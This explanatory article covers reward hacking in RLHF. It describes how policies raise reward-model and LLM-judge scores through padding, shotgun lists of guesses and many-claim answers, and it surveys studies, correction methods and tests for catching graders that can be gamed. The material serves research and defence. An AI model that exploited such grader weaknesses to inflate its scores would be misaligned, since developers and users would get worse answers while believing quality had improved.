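# How reward models can be gamed by listing many plausible answers, and how to prevent it

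## What a reward model is, and why a longer list can score higher

A reward model is a program that takes a question and a language model's answer and returns a number predicting how much people would like the answer. Developers build reward models because nobody can fully specify what makes an answer good, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT and strongly influences the tone and format of chat assistants.

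The score is a stand-in for quality, and training can raise it without making the answers more useful. Some of the simplest ways to do this rely on quantity, such as writing a longer answer, naming several candidates when only one was requested, or making thirty statements of which a few happen to earn credit. Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*. The *grader*, which supplies the score, may be a reward model, a second language model with written instructions, or an ordinary program.

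### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is a large set of choices. A person receives a prompt and two answers to it, and picks the better answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual next step. Engineers take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into one number, r. They score both answers of each pair and adjust the model until the scores fit the choices as well as they can. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

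P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose two answers have scores r(A) = 1.5 and r(B) = 0.5. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is 0.368, and the formula gives 1/1.368, or 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training also changes the two scores about 2.7 times as much if the person chose B, because the model considered that choice less likely. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73 per cent because the formula uses only the difference, so a score has meaning only when compared with another score for the same prompt.

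The calculation uses only which answer people chose, not why. Suppose the two answers in each pair differ by one list item, and people chose the longer answer 60 times in 100, mostly because the extra item was the one they needed. A reward model that fitted these choices only by counting items would learn to add ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, per item. Five extra items would then add about 2 points, whatever they contained, and the formula would predict that 88 people in 100 prefer the longer list, even though nobody had compared lists that differed by five items. Real reward models learn far more than a count of items, but Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF.

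The choices are also less reliable than they look in a dataset. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and warns that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. A labeller with two minutes to judge a list of eight items will probably not check all eight.

### Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

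Developers use a grader in two main ways. One is best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers to the same prompt, the grader scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Even this can make a flaw more common. Suppose 5 per cent of answers contain a flaw that the grader overrates so badly that they beat every sound answer. With n = 16, the user gets a flawed answer in 1 − 0.95^16 of cases, or 56 per cent. With n = 64, the figure is 96 per cent.

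Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a batch of answers, the grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjusted policy then writes the next batch, so a habit that earned reward turns up more often and can earn reward again.

To hold this in check, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward:

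objective = average reward − λ × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of the model before training, and λ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that the penalty limits the damage from a grader's errors without correcting them, and that it also holds back real improvements. Best-of-n causes less drift, since its divergence cannot exceed ln n − (n−1)/n, which is about 3.2 for n = 64. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning drifted much further, and scores from a larger reward model not used in training sometimes fell while the training objective kept improving.

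### Why pressure finds the errors

Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses it for graders that accept every right answer and also some wrong ones. For illustration, such a grader might at first accept 50 per cent of a policy's answers, a tenth of them wrong, so that 45 per cent of all answers are right. If it later accepts 60 per cent, three tenths of them wrong, only 42 per cent of all answers are right, so the score has risen by ten points while correctness has fallen by three. The paper proves that the training record alone (prompts, answers and the grader's verdicts) cannot reveal this, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were right. To detect it, someone has to check accepted answers against independent knowledge of what is correct.

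Training can drift towards wrong answers that a grader accepts, partly because it selects for high scores. A grader's overratings and underratings may roughly cancel out over a random sample of answers, but they do not among the top-scored ones. An answer can reach the top by being good or by being overrated, and a search through many answers finds more of both.

Reinforcement learning also leads the policy to produce kinds of answers that people never compared in the reward model's training data. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues built, small by present standards, agreed with people on 67 to 72 per cent of new pairs from a dataset of assistant dialogues. About 8 per cent of the answers in that dataset were lists, both among those people preferred and among those they rejected. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers were lists, an increase that could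 not have been predicted by counting lists in the preference data. Averaging the scores of five reward models did not help, because all five erred in the same direction.

A grader can have many flaws, and a policy will not find all of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with a language model as its only grader. To predict which flaw the policy would exploit first, they multiplied two rates for each flaw: how often the policy produced the matching kind of answer before training, and how often the grader accepted it. The product gave the correct prediction in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, while the acceptance rate alone did so in six. Exploitation appeared only on hard problems, where a worthless answer that the grader accepts is often the only one in its batch to receive any reward.

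The flaws in that experiment were near-empty strings, such as a lone opening brace. Policies write these so rarely that Lyu and colleagues first had to introduce them by fine-tuning. Lists wouldn't require this step, because language models already write long, hedged answers all the time. If the product rule also applies to lists, which nobody has shown, a reward model that slightly overrates lists could do more harm in training than one that greatly overrates near-empty strings.

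### Three kinds of grader

The evidence on this problem comes mainly from three kinds of grader. The first, the preference-trained reward model described above, returns a single number without explanation and needs no description of what the answer should contain.

An LLM judge is a general language model that scores or compares answers by following a prompt. When a correct answer is known, developers can include it in the prompt as a reference, and the judge checks whether the policy's answer matches it. This method suits mathematics and short factual questions, but it doesn't define what counts as a match when the policy gives several answers.

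For longer answers, developers give the LLM judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 7 out of 10. Lambert reprints prompts that developers use to generate rubrics with a language model. One requires each criterion to test a single thing and have a weight from 1 to 10.

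Some LLM judges work without a reference answer or a rubric. The judge prompt for MT-Bench, a well-known chat benchmark, includes instructions to consider depth and level of detail and, a few lines later, not to let length influence the verdict. A judge probably cannot fully follow both instructions.

A result for one grader need not hold for another. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 4 billion parameters to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. In this narrow task, a program can compute exactly which features of the request decided the outcome. One grader checked only whether the reasons given were enough to settle the decision, so superfluous reasons did not lower the score. The score reached 0.940 while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667, and one late explanation cited eight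 reasons where three mattered. The explanations did not get noticeably wordier, so a length limit would not have caught the problem. When the same starting model was trained with an exact grader, which penalizes superfluous reasons, its faithfulness improved to about 0.87.

An LLM judge in the same experiment did no harm, but it only identified which reasons an explanation cited. An exact formula did the rest of the scoring, so this result is weak evidence about judges that score whole answers.

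How a judge is asked to assess answers can matter as much as which model does the judging. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested a judge without reference answers on solutions to school mathematics problems, written by policies that had learned to exploit such judging. The judge accepted 62 to 64 per cent of the wrong solutions when it assessed them directly. When it had to commit to its own solution first, it accepted at most 1 per cent of the same wrong solutions.

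How well a rubric grader works depends on the strength of its judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges on medical and science questions, a weak one that agreed with a reference panel on 76 to 82 per cent of verdicts and a strong one that agreed on 92 per cent. In training against the weak judge, the judge's score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close together. Builders still have to test whether a published result holds for their own grader.

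### Padding, shotgun answers and many-claim answers

Consider the question "Which planet in the Solar System is the hottest?" The answer is Venus, and one word would do.

Padding is text that adds length or the look of thoroughness but no needed content. A padded answer might read: "The Solar System has eight planets, each with its own fascinating climate. Temperature depends on many factors, and it is important to consider them carefully. Taking everything into account, the hottest planet is Venus." The answer is correct, and the padding only wastes the reader's time. Padding raises the score most when the grader has learned to associate length with quality.

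A shotgun answer gives several competing guesses to a question that asks for one answer. Asked which planet is hottest, a policy might respond, "It could be Mercury, which is closest to the Sun, or Venus, or possibly Jupiter, whose core is extremely hot." The asker learns little from this. If the grader gives full credit whenever the right name appears anywhere in the text, this answer scores as well as "Venus". When the policy is uncertain, each extra guess adds a chance of a match.

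A many-claim answer makes many separate statements, some of which are likely to earn credit: "Venus is the hottest planet. Its atmosphere is mostly carbon dioxide, its clouds contain sulphuric acid, it has no moons, its day is longer than its year, and its surface pressure is about twice that of Earth." The last statement is badly wrong, since the pressure is roughly ninety times Earth's. Under a rubric with points for the atmosphere and the clouds, the answer would earn both and lose no points for the wrong pressure unless the rubric had a criterion about errors.

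The three behaviors overlap, and one answer can show all of them. They are still worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. A word limit reduces padding but still allows "Mercury, Venus or Jupiter", and a rule against multiple guesses does nothing about a padded answer whose only guess is Venus.

### When a list is the right answer

A ban on lists would be easy to enforce but would make many answers worse. A doctor who sees a patient with sudden chest pain should consider a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a tear in the aorta and acid reflux, because the evidence does not yet show which it is and missing a dangerous condition could be fatal. A good list puts the likely and the dangerous conditions first and names the tests that would tell them apart. Once those tests point to reflux, repeating all four conditions would evade the question.

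Ambiguous questions call for lists too. Someone who asks when Georgia declared independence may mean the country, which left the Soviet Union in 1991, or the American state, which joined the other colonies in 1776. An answer that labels each date as the country's or the state's lets the asker pick the right one, while "1776 or 1991" leaves them to guess. Requests for ideas also call for lists, because no single item is correct. Ten distinct names for a bakery are more useful than one, but ten variations on "The Daily Loaf" add little.

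In each of these cases, the asker would want the extra items even if no grader existed, which is a fair test of whether a list is useful or opportunistic. A grader should reward useful lists and withhold credit from opportunistic ones, but the wording of an answer isn't always enough to distinguish them. "Mercury, Venus and Jupiter" is a perfect reply to "Name three planets" but a poor one to "Which planet is the hottest?", so the grader needs some description of what the question requires.

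## Why preference-trained reward models favour long and list-shaped answers, and how to correct them

A labeller who cannot check every item in a ten-point list may still prefer it to a three-sentence answer because it looks more thorough. The training data look the same whether the list is actually better or only longer.

### How padding reverses a ranking

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferred and rejected answers in four large preference datasets. One holds about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people choose between two models' answers. In that dataset, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, and lists appeared in 39 per cent of preferred answers and 32 per cent of rejected ones. The gaps were wider in a dataset where GPT-4 made the choices. Preferred answers there averaged 325 words and rejected ones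 239, and lists appeared in 62 per cent of preferred answers and 50 per cent of rejected ones.

These gaps don't prove that anyone chose badly, since a longer answer often contains more of what the reader wanted. But they give a reward model something easy to learn. Every answer has a length, whereas recognizing a correct answer takes knowledge of the subject. A reward model that judges quality poorly can still improve its predictions by giving some credit for length. In simplified form:

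score = quality + b × length

Here b is the credit for each extra word. Suppose b is 0.01, answer A has a quality of 3.0, answer B has a quality of 2.2, and both are 60 words long. Their scores are 3.6 and 2.8, so A wins. If we add 120 words of filler to B, its quality stays at 2.2 but its score rises to 4.0, so B wins. The ranking reverses once the filler passes 80 words, which is the quality gap of 0.8 divided by b. With all 120 words added, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that 60% of people prefer B, compared with 31% on quality alone.

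Real reward models show signs of relying on such cues. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six reward models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on human rankings of assistant answers. They then replaced each test question with the words "empty prompt" or with an unrelated question. The models still chose the same answer as before in over 85 per cent of pairs. Their accuracy was 56 to 64 per cent with the real questions and 58 to 65 per cent with "empty prompt", whereas a grader that checked whether the answer fitted the question should have lost much of its accuracy. The answer labelled as better was the longer one in 60 per cent of the test pairs, so a rule that always picked the longer answer would have been right about as often as the models. Some of the models' consistency may come from merits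 that can be judged without the question, such as fluency, rather than from length.

To isolate length more directly, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, took about 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had a language model rewrite the answers at other lengths with the same meaning. In 47 per cent of the pairs, more than half of the rewrites reversed the reward model's ranking. This figure overstates the problem for preference data in general, because length bias is most likely to appear in pairs that the longer answer had won.

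Once a reward model gives credit for length, padding is often the easiest way for a policy to raise its score. Almost any language model can lengthen almost any answer, but it may be unable to improve its answer to a hard question. With b at 0.01, a hundred words of filler add a full point to the score whether or not the model can improve the answer.

### Length as the whole reward, and errors that reward models share

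*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested a reward based only on length. According to *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), this reward could reproduce most of the improvements that existing reward models had produced in RLHF. Training with those reward models may have mostly made answers longer, or the tests may also have favoured length. In either case, a better test score after preference training is weak evidence of better content.

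Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models did not stop the spread of lists, although they had tried to make the models' errors differ. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. They then built two kinds of ensemble, one from five reward models with different pretraining and the other from five that shared their pretraining but not their fine-tuning. Only the difference between the two scores in a pair affects reward-model training, so the team gave the models a common zero point by adding a small penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores towards zero.

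The ensembles did improve best-of-n selection among summaries of Reddit posts. A single reward model of the largest size picked summaries that beat the starting policy's 85.3 per cent of the time, as judged by a still larger reward model. The figure rose to 87.3 per cent for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and to 90 per cent for one whose members were pretrained separately.

Even with the better kind of ensemble, reinforcement learning doubled the length of the summaries and the amount of text they copied from the original post, though the preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the researchers instead trained the model for factual consistency, its summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The direction of the shared error therefore depends on what the graders were trained to score.

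Averaging several reward models does not remove an error they all share. If five reward models add 0.008, 0.009, 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 points per word, their average still adds 0.010. Disagreement among the models is not a reliable warning either. Eisenstein et al. cite earlier findings that ensembles show uncertainty on borderline cases but too little on inputs far from their training data. The models may all extend the same mistaken trend to the unfamiliar answers that policy training produces.

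### Lists and bold type as cues

To separate layout from content, Zhang and colleagues collected model answers that contained a feature such as a list or bold type, and made a second version of each with that feature removed. They made 200 pairs for each feature. A reward model that ignored layout would score the version with the feature higher about half the time. The table shows how often that version scored higher, with ties counted as half a win.

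| Reward model | Version with a list wins | Version with bold type wins |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 93.5% | 97% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.75% | 99.25% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 84% | 77.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 68.5% | 95.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 50.5% | 98% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 50% | 37.5% |

Biases vary so much between reward models that a builder cannot assume a model has a particular one. ArmoRM almost always favoured bold type but did not favour lists, perhaps because it scores several content-related attributes separately. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX fine-tuned to remove several other biases. The fine-tuning weakened the preference for bold type but strengthened the preference for lists from 68.5 to 84 per cent. It therefore makes sense, after any repair, to repeat the tests for biases that the repair did not target.

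Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang's team removed every answer with a list from a preference dataset, and a reward model trained on the rest chose the list version 51 per cent of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same text without it. The figure rose to 71.5 per cent when these pairs made up 0.14 per cent of the data, which is about 100 pairs at most, and to 77.5 per cent when they made up 0.7 per cent. No rejected answer in this experiment contained a list. In ordinary data some do, so 100 such pairs would probably have less effect.

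The researchers next trained policies against a reward model that they had biased towards both lists and bold type. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they trained the policy on pairs of its own answers, ranked by the reward model. A policy trained on a single batch of pairs, all generated at the start, came to use more lists and bold type. When the policy instead wrote new answers for each of three rounds, it reached about the same level after a third of the data and then exceeded it. Policies trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, also ended up using more of both features than the policy trained with single-batch DPO.

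### Subtracting the effect of length from a finished reward model

The simplest correction is a flat penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per word or character from every score. In the example above, subtracting 0.01 per word would restore the correct ranking. The right amount is hard to find because reward models have different scales and biases. Huang and colleagues applied the same penalty, 0.001 per character, to many reward models. It helped most of them, but it had no effect on one whose scores covered a much wider range, and it made others favour short answers.

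Their own method estimates the correction from the scores, without any retraining:

1. Score a large batch of answers and record the length of each.
2. For each length, estimate the typical score from answers of similar length, giving the closest lengths the most weight.
3. Subtract that typical score from the answer's own score.

Suppose answers typically score 2.9 at 60 words and 4.1 at 180 words. Subtracting the typical score for its length takes answer A from 3.6 to 0.7 and the padded answer B from 4.0 to −0.1, so A wins by 0.8, the original gap in quality. The method doesn't assume that the length effect is linear over the whole range, and it processed 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor.

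On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one is known to be better, the method raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by about 3 points on average. In the worst case, accuracy fell by about one point. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points when the method was applied to a count of headings, list items and bold phrases instead of length, so it can also correct for layout that a program can count.

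The corrected scores also worked better for training. Huang's team used them to train Llama-3-8B with DPO, then had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with a reference model's. They reported a length-controlled win rate, which is statistically adjusted to remove the estimated effect of length on GPT-4's verdicts. The win rate was 41.8 per cent with the original scores, 50.0 with the flat penalty and 51.4 with the new method. Answers averaged 1,967 characters before training, 2,404 after training on the original scores and 1,867 after training on the corrected ones.

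This measure tends to favour any method that shortens answers, because it treats length the same way the correction does. The average over eight ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics and factual knowledge, is a more independent check. It was 62.7 before training, 60.5 after training on the original scores and 61.9 after training on the corrected ones. The correction recovered most of the loss but did not improve on the untrained model, and the flat penalty already provided most of the correction's advantage.

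### Training quality and length apart

A builder who is willing to retrain the reward model can try to separate the two influences inside it. Chen and colleagues proposed such a design, ODIN, in 2024. The reward model gets two output layers, or heads, one for quality and one for length. The sum of their scores has to predict people's choices, while an additional term in the training loss pushes the heads apart:

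loss = preference loss + λ × (|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length))

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers, and λ sets the strength of the separation. The loss falls as the quality score becomes less correlated with length and the length score becomes more correlated with it. The length head learns the part of people's choices that length can explain, and policy training then uses only the quality head.

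Zhang and colleagues adapted the design to layout by replacing length with a count of list items or bold words. Many batches contained hardly any bold type, which made the correlation unstable, and correcting for bold type anyway lowered accuracy on the chat part of RewardBench from 98.3 to 84.2 per cent. They fixed the instability by grouping training pairs so that answers with the feature appeared in the same batches, and by skipping the extra term for batches without any. The list version then won 54 per cent of the time instead of 92.5, and accuracy on every part of RewardBench stayed the same or improved. Deleting all training pairs with lists or bold type also removed the bias, but it discarded 57 per cent of the data and produced a less accurate reward model.

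ODIN penalizes a correlation, which mainly captures straight-line relationships. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measures the shape of the length effect before correcting it. Its method, FiMi-RM, has three stages. First, an ordinary reward model learns from people's choices and picks up the usual length bias. Second, a small network learns to predict that model's score from the answer's length alone, which gives a curve. Third, the reward model continues to learn from people's choices while a penalty discourages scores that follow the curve. The two models alternate, training for eight steps each, so that the curve stays up to date as the bias shrinks.

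The curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and then flattened, sometimes with a slight decline. A correction based on a straight line fitted to such a curve would typically subtract too much from the scores of the longest answers. The data were dialogue replies, mostly under 300 tokens long, so the curve for a two-page report could look quite different.

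The fitted-curve correction lowered a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 80.7 to 73.6 per cent on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, and raised it from 56.9 to 65.7 per cent on pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1 to 69.8 per cent, so a builder who looked only at that number would miss the benefit. In best-of-8 selection, the length-controlled win rate rose from 68.3 to 72.6 per cent and the unadjusted rate from 73.8 to 76.4. ODIN reached 71.4 and 75.6 per cent in the same test, about one point below the fitted curve on each measure.

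Other re-runs of ODIN gave mixed results. In tests by Cai and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reward model from 59.3 to 67.6 per cent but lowered that of a smaller one from 59.1 to 56.1 per cent. When Kim and colleagues rebuilt it on a 3-billion-parameter model, it halved the length of the policy's answers and cut the unadjusted win rate from 28.5 to 11.3 per cent. The researchers who did these re-runs were all proposing rival methods, and they may have tuned ODIN less carefully than their own.

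### Comparisons in which length cannot help

Two further methods change the comparisons from which the reward model learns and leave its design alone. Kim, Oh and Lee use counterfactual pairs, in which only one factor varies. Suppose the reward model scores a long answer A above a shorter answer B. A language model rewrites A at B's length while keeping its meaning. If the reward model now scores B higher, length was probably the reason A scored higher originally, and the method adds the pair to the training data with B preferred to the rewritten A. For a second set of pairs, the language model removes details from A or replaces information while keeping its length fixed, and the reward model learns to score the original above the damaged version. The procedure produced about 412,000 training pairs.

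The researchers tested the result on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. The original reward model agreed with 24.9 per cent of these votes and the retrained one with 49.3 per cent, which is a large improvement but no better than chance. On the first version of RewardBench, where chance is also 50 per cent, average accuracy rose from 48.6 to 50.6 per cent, but accuracy on the chat questions fell from 71.8 to 49.1 per cent. Without its length bias, this small reward model could barely tell better answers from worse ones on these tests.

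The policy trained against it still improved. Its answers shrank from about 2,050 to 1,120 characters, while the unadjusted win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 28.5 to 32.6 per cent and the length-controlled rate from 19.0 to 37.2. It is unclear why such a weak grader produced a better policy, though possibly it no longer pushed the policy towards filler. The labels are another weak point, because the verdict for B comes from the reward model's own reversal. If that reversal was a mistake, training on the new pair reinforces it.

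Response-conditioned modelling, the method of Cai and colleagues, trains the reward model to compare scores for the same answer under two prompts. For a preferred answer of 120 words, one prompt is the original question and the other adds an instruction to use 50 words or fewer. The answer breaks that instruction, so the reward model has to score it lower under the second prompt. For a rejected answer, the added instruction is one that the answer satisfies, so the score has to go up. Because the text is identical in each comparison, its length alone cannot explain the difference in score, but the reward model can learn whether the length suits the request.

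The researchers had earlier tried a more direct approach, adding length instructions to ordinary pairs of different answers. The reward models learned to check the length but became worse at judging content. The new method needs both the preferred and the rejected answers. With only one of the two, accuracy dropped to between 50 and 59 per cent.

To test how well reward models judge content, Cai's team had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, making the better answer longer in one version and shorter in the other. Ordinary reward models picked the better answer in 54 to 61 per cent of cases, ODIN in 56 to 68 per cent, and response-conditioned models in 70 to 73 per cent. Response conditioning improved accuracy for all six starting models, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters. It roughly doubles the number of training pairs.

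### When the longer answer deserves to win

All of these corrections face the objection that longer answers are sometimes better. A software installation guide that covers the common errors is longer than one that leaves them out, and most readers would be right to prefer it. A flat correction for length can penalize the better guide.

Correcting for length can penalise longer answers that are actually better. Suppose a 180-word guide has a quality of 3.0 and a 60-word guide has a quality of 2.6. The reward model adds 0.006 per word, so the scores are 4.08 and 2.96, and the better guide wins. But longer answers in the data also tend to be better, by 0.004 per word on average. An estimate of the length effect based on the scores combines the two, giving 0.01 per word. Subtracting that amount leaves scores of 2.28 and 2.36, and the worse guide wins. Huang's method avoids this error only if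 answers of different lengths are equally good on average, an assumption the researchers state explicitly. For cases where it doesn't hold, they suggest a constant that reduces the size of the correction, but someone still has to choose its value. Zhao and colleagues likewise concede that people often prefer detail for good reasons, and that a correlation of exactly zero between length and reward may be the wrong target.

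Adaptive methods are based on the idea that the right amount of credit for length depends on the question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate by ignoring the legitimate influence of length on people's choices. Their method adjusts the influence of length to suit each question, and they report less unnecessary text and better answers. Response-conditioned modelling adapts more narrowly, to length limits that the user states.

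Unlike a flat penalty, an adaptive method can treat a request for a detailed guide differently from a request for a date. But it still has to learn from people's choices how long the answer to each kind of question should be. If labellers preferred long answers about medieval history because they could not check them, the method may learn to favour long answers on that subject.

### Why a short list of guesses escapes correction

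The shotgun answer "Mercury, Venus or Jupiter" is one word shorter than "Venus is the hottest planet", so a length penalty lowers the correct answer's score slightly more. Counting list items or bold words doesn't help either, because the three names appear in an ordinary sentence with no list formatting or bold. If a reward model credits an answer for containing the right name somewhere, that credit is part of the formula's quality term, so correcting for length or layout doesn't remove it.

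Two of these methods might also work against answers that list several guesses, though neither team reports trying this. Kim's pairs of equal length already train a reward model to tell good content from damaged content, and a builder could add pairs in which the damaged version replaces one firm answer with several guesses. Cai and colleagues suggest that their approach could in theory cover instructions other than length. The reward model would then have to give a list of guesses a lower score once the prompt adds "Give exactly one answer."

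None of the experiments described here tested a preference-trained reward model on short answers that list competing guesses, so they don't show whether such a list would score higher than a single correct answer or a single wrong one. The comparison with a wrong answer may matter more in training, because a policy with low confidence in any single answer can either list several or give one that may be wrong.

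## Testing a grader for this weakness before training against it

A builder can test how a grader treats padding and lists of guesses without training a policy. They take answers of known quality, change one thing about each, and count how often the grader's verdict changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for such a change. It must preserve the answer's correctness and, as far as possible, its meaning, and it must be large enough for a biased grader to react to it.

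The direction of the changes in verdict matters as much as their number. If lengthening 400 answers turns 20 rejections into acceptances and 20 acceptances into rejections, the grader is erratic, but a policy gains nothing on average from writing more. If all 40 changes are from rejection to acceptance, writing more raises the acceptance rate by ten percentage points.

### Four changes and their controls

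| Change to the answer | What it isolates | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a list in other words | Credit for length alone | Two identical answers, which should tie |
| Add true but irrelevant statements | Credit for the number of statements | Filler of the same length that states no facts |
| Add competing wrong guesses | Credit for a match anywhere in the answer | The wrong guesses without the right one, and a single wrong guess |
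| Change only the layout | Credit for headings, bullets and bold type | A check that the words are the same, and people's own preferences |

Irrelevant facts need the filler control because they add both length and claims to an answer, and either could raise the score. For example, the answer "Venus" might gain one sentence about the planet's clouds and another about its lack of moons. Someone also has to check the added facts, since a false one would justify a lower score.

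A grader that always preferred the shorter answer would pass both of these tests, so the set also needs pairs in which the longer answer is better. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, made 25 such pairs by truncating complete answers.

Four answers to the question about the hottest planet are enough to test how a grader handles competing guesses: "Venus", "Mercury, Venus or Jupiter", "Mercury, Jupiter or Mars", and "Mercury". Comparing the list that contains Venus with "Venus" alone shows whether the grader penalizes extra guesses. Comparing the same list with "Mercury" alone shows what an uncertain policy would gain by listing. The list without Venus shows whether the grader checks for the correct name or rewards any list.

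The builder must decide in advance which verdict is correct, because published judge prompts differ. The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tells the judge to reject an answer that gives several possibilities without choosing one. The prompt in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tells the judge to accept an answer if any part agrees with the reference, so it would probably accept "Mercury, Venus or Jupiter". On 235 answers, that second judge agreed with one human rater 90 per cent of the time and with another 86 per cent. But the raters applied the same criteria as the judge, so their agreement doesn't show whether the criteria are too lenient.

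A judge that compares two answers may also favour whichever comes first, so testers usually show it each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. For a judge that scores one answer at a time, *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, uses three reference answers: the model solution, the model solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts of the case. A judge that gives the second or third a good mark is rewarding text for sounding legal.

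A test of a reward model should measure how often padding a worse answer raises its score above that of a plain better one. *reWordBench* (2025) applied meaning-preserving and similar changes to a standard set of answer pairs and found large drops in reward models' accuracy. The models' ranking also changed, so the best model on the original pairs was not necessarily the best on the altered ones.

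### When the rewrite changes more than it should

Most builders will ask a language model to make the altered answers, and language models rarely change only what they are told to change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o almost always corrects typing errors when rewriting for another purpose. If the rewrite was meant only to make an answer longer, a reward model that penalizes typing errors would seem to be rewarding length.

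The remedy is to rewrite the answer twice, first lengthening it and then shortening the result, and to compare the scores of the two rewrites. Suppose a short answer with typos scores 2.0, its lengthened version 2.9 and the re-shortened version 2.5. Comparing the lengthened version with the original would credit length with 0.9 points. Comparing the two rewrites credits it with 0.4, because the other 0.5 came from correcting the typos.

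This works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the score doesn't depend on length. A model that drops useful details whenever it shortens an answer would break the first condition, so a person still has to read a sample of the rewrites. The second rewrite can also hold another factor fixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), one prompt makes an answer vague by having it mention many aspects without detail, and the next makes it concrete again at roughly the same length, so length cannot explain much of the difference in score.

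For layout, a short program that strips or adds markup is safer than a language model because it cannot touch the words.

### The repetitive-list test and later judges

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, devised the best-known test of this kind. They took 23 model answers that contained a numbered list and asked GPT-4 to rephrase each list without adding information. They put the rephrased list before the original, so an answer with five items became one with ten. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version.

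Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3 per cent), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7 per cent). All three judges declared a tie when shown two identical answers, so the failures were not random preferences between equal texts. GPT-4's low failure rate is only weakly reassuring, because with 23 answers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent, and because GPT-4 had also written the rephrased lists.

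Newer judges still vary in how susceptible they are to the problem. On the verbosity test in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), GPT-4o chose correctly 72 per cent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 53 per cent. Adding a separate model that looked for signs of bias in the judges' reasoning raised the accuracy of all three above 92 per cent.

Soumik tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A second set of at least 50 pairs varied only the layout, comparing headings and bullets with plain prose.

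| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for formatted text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

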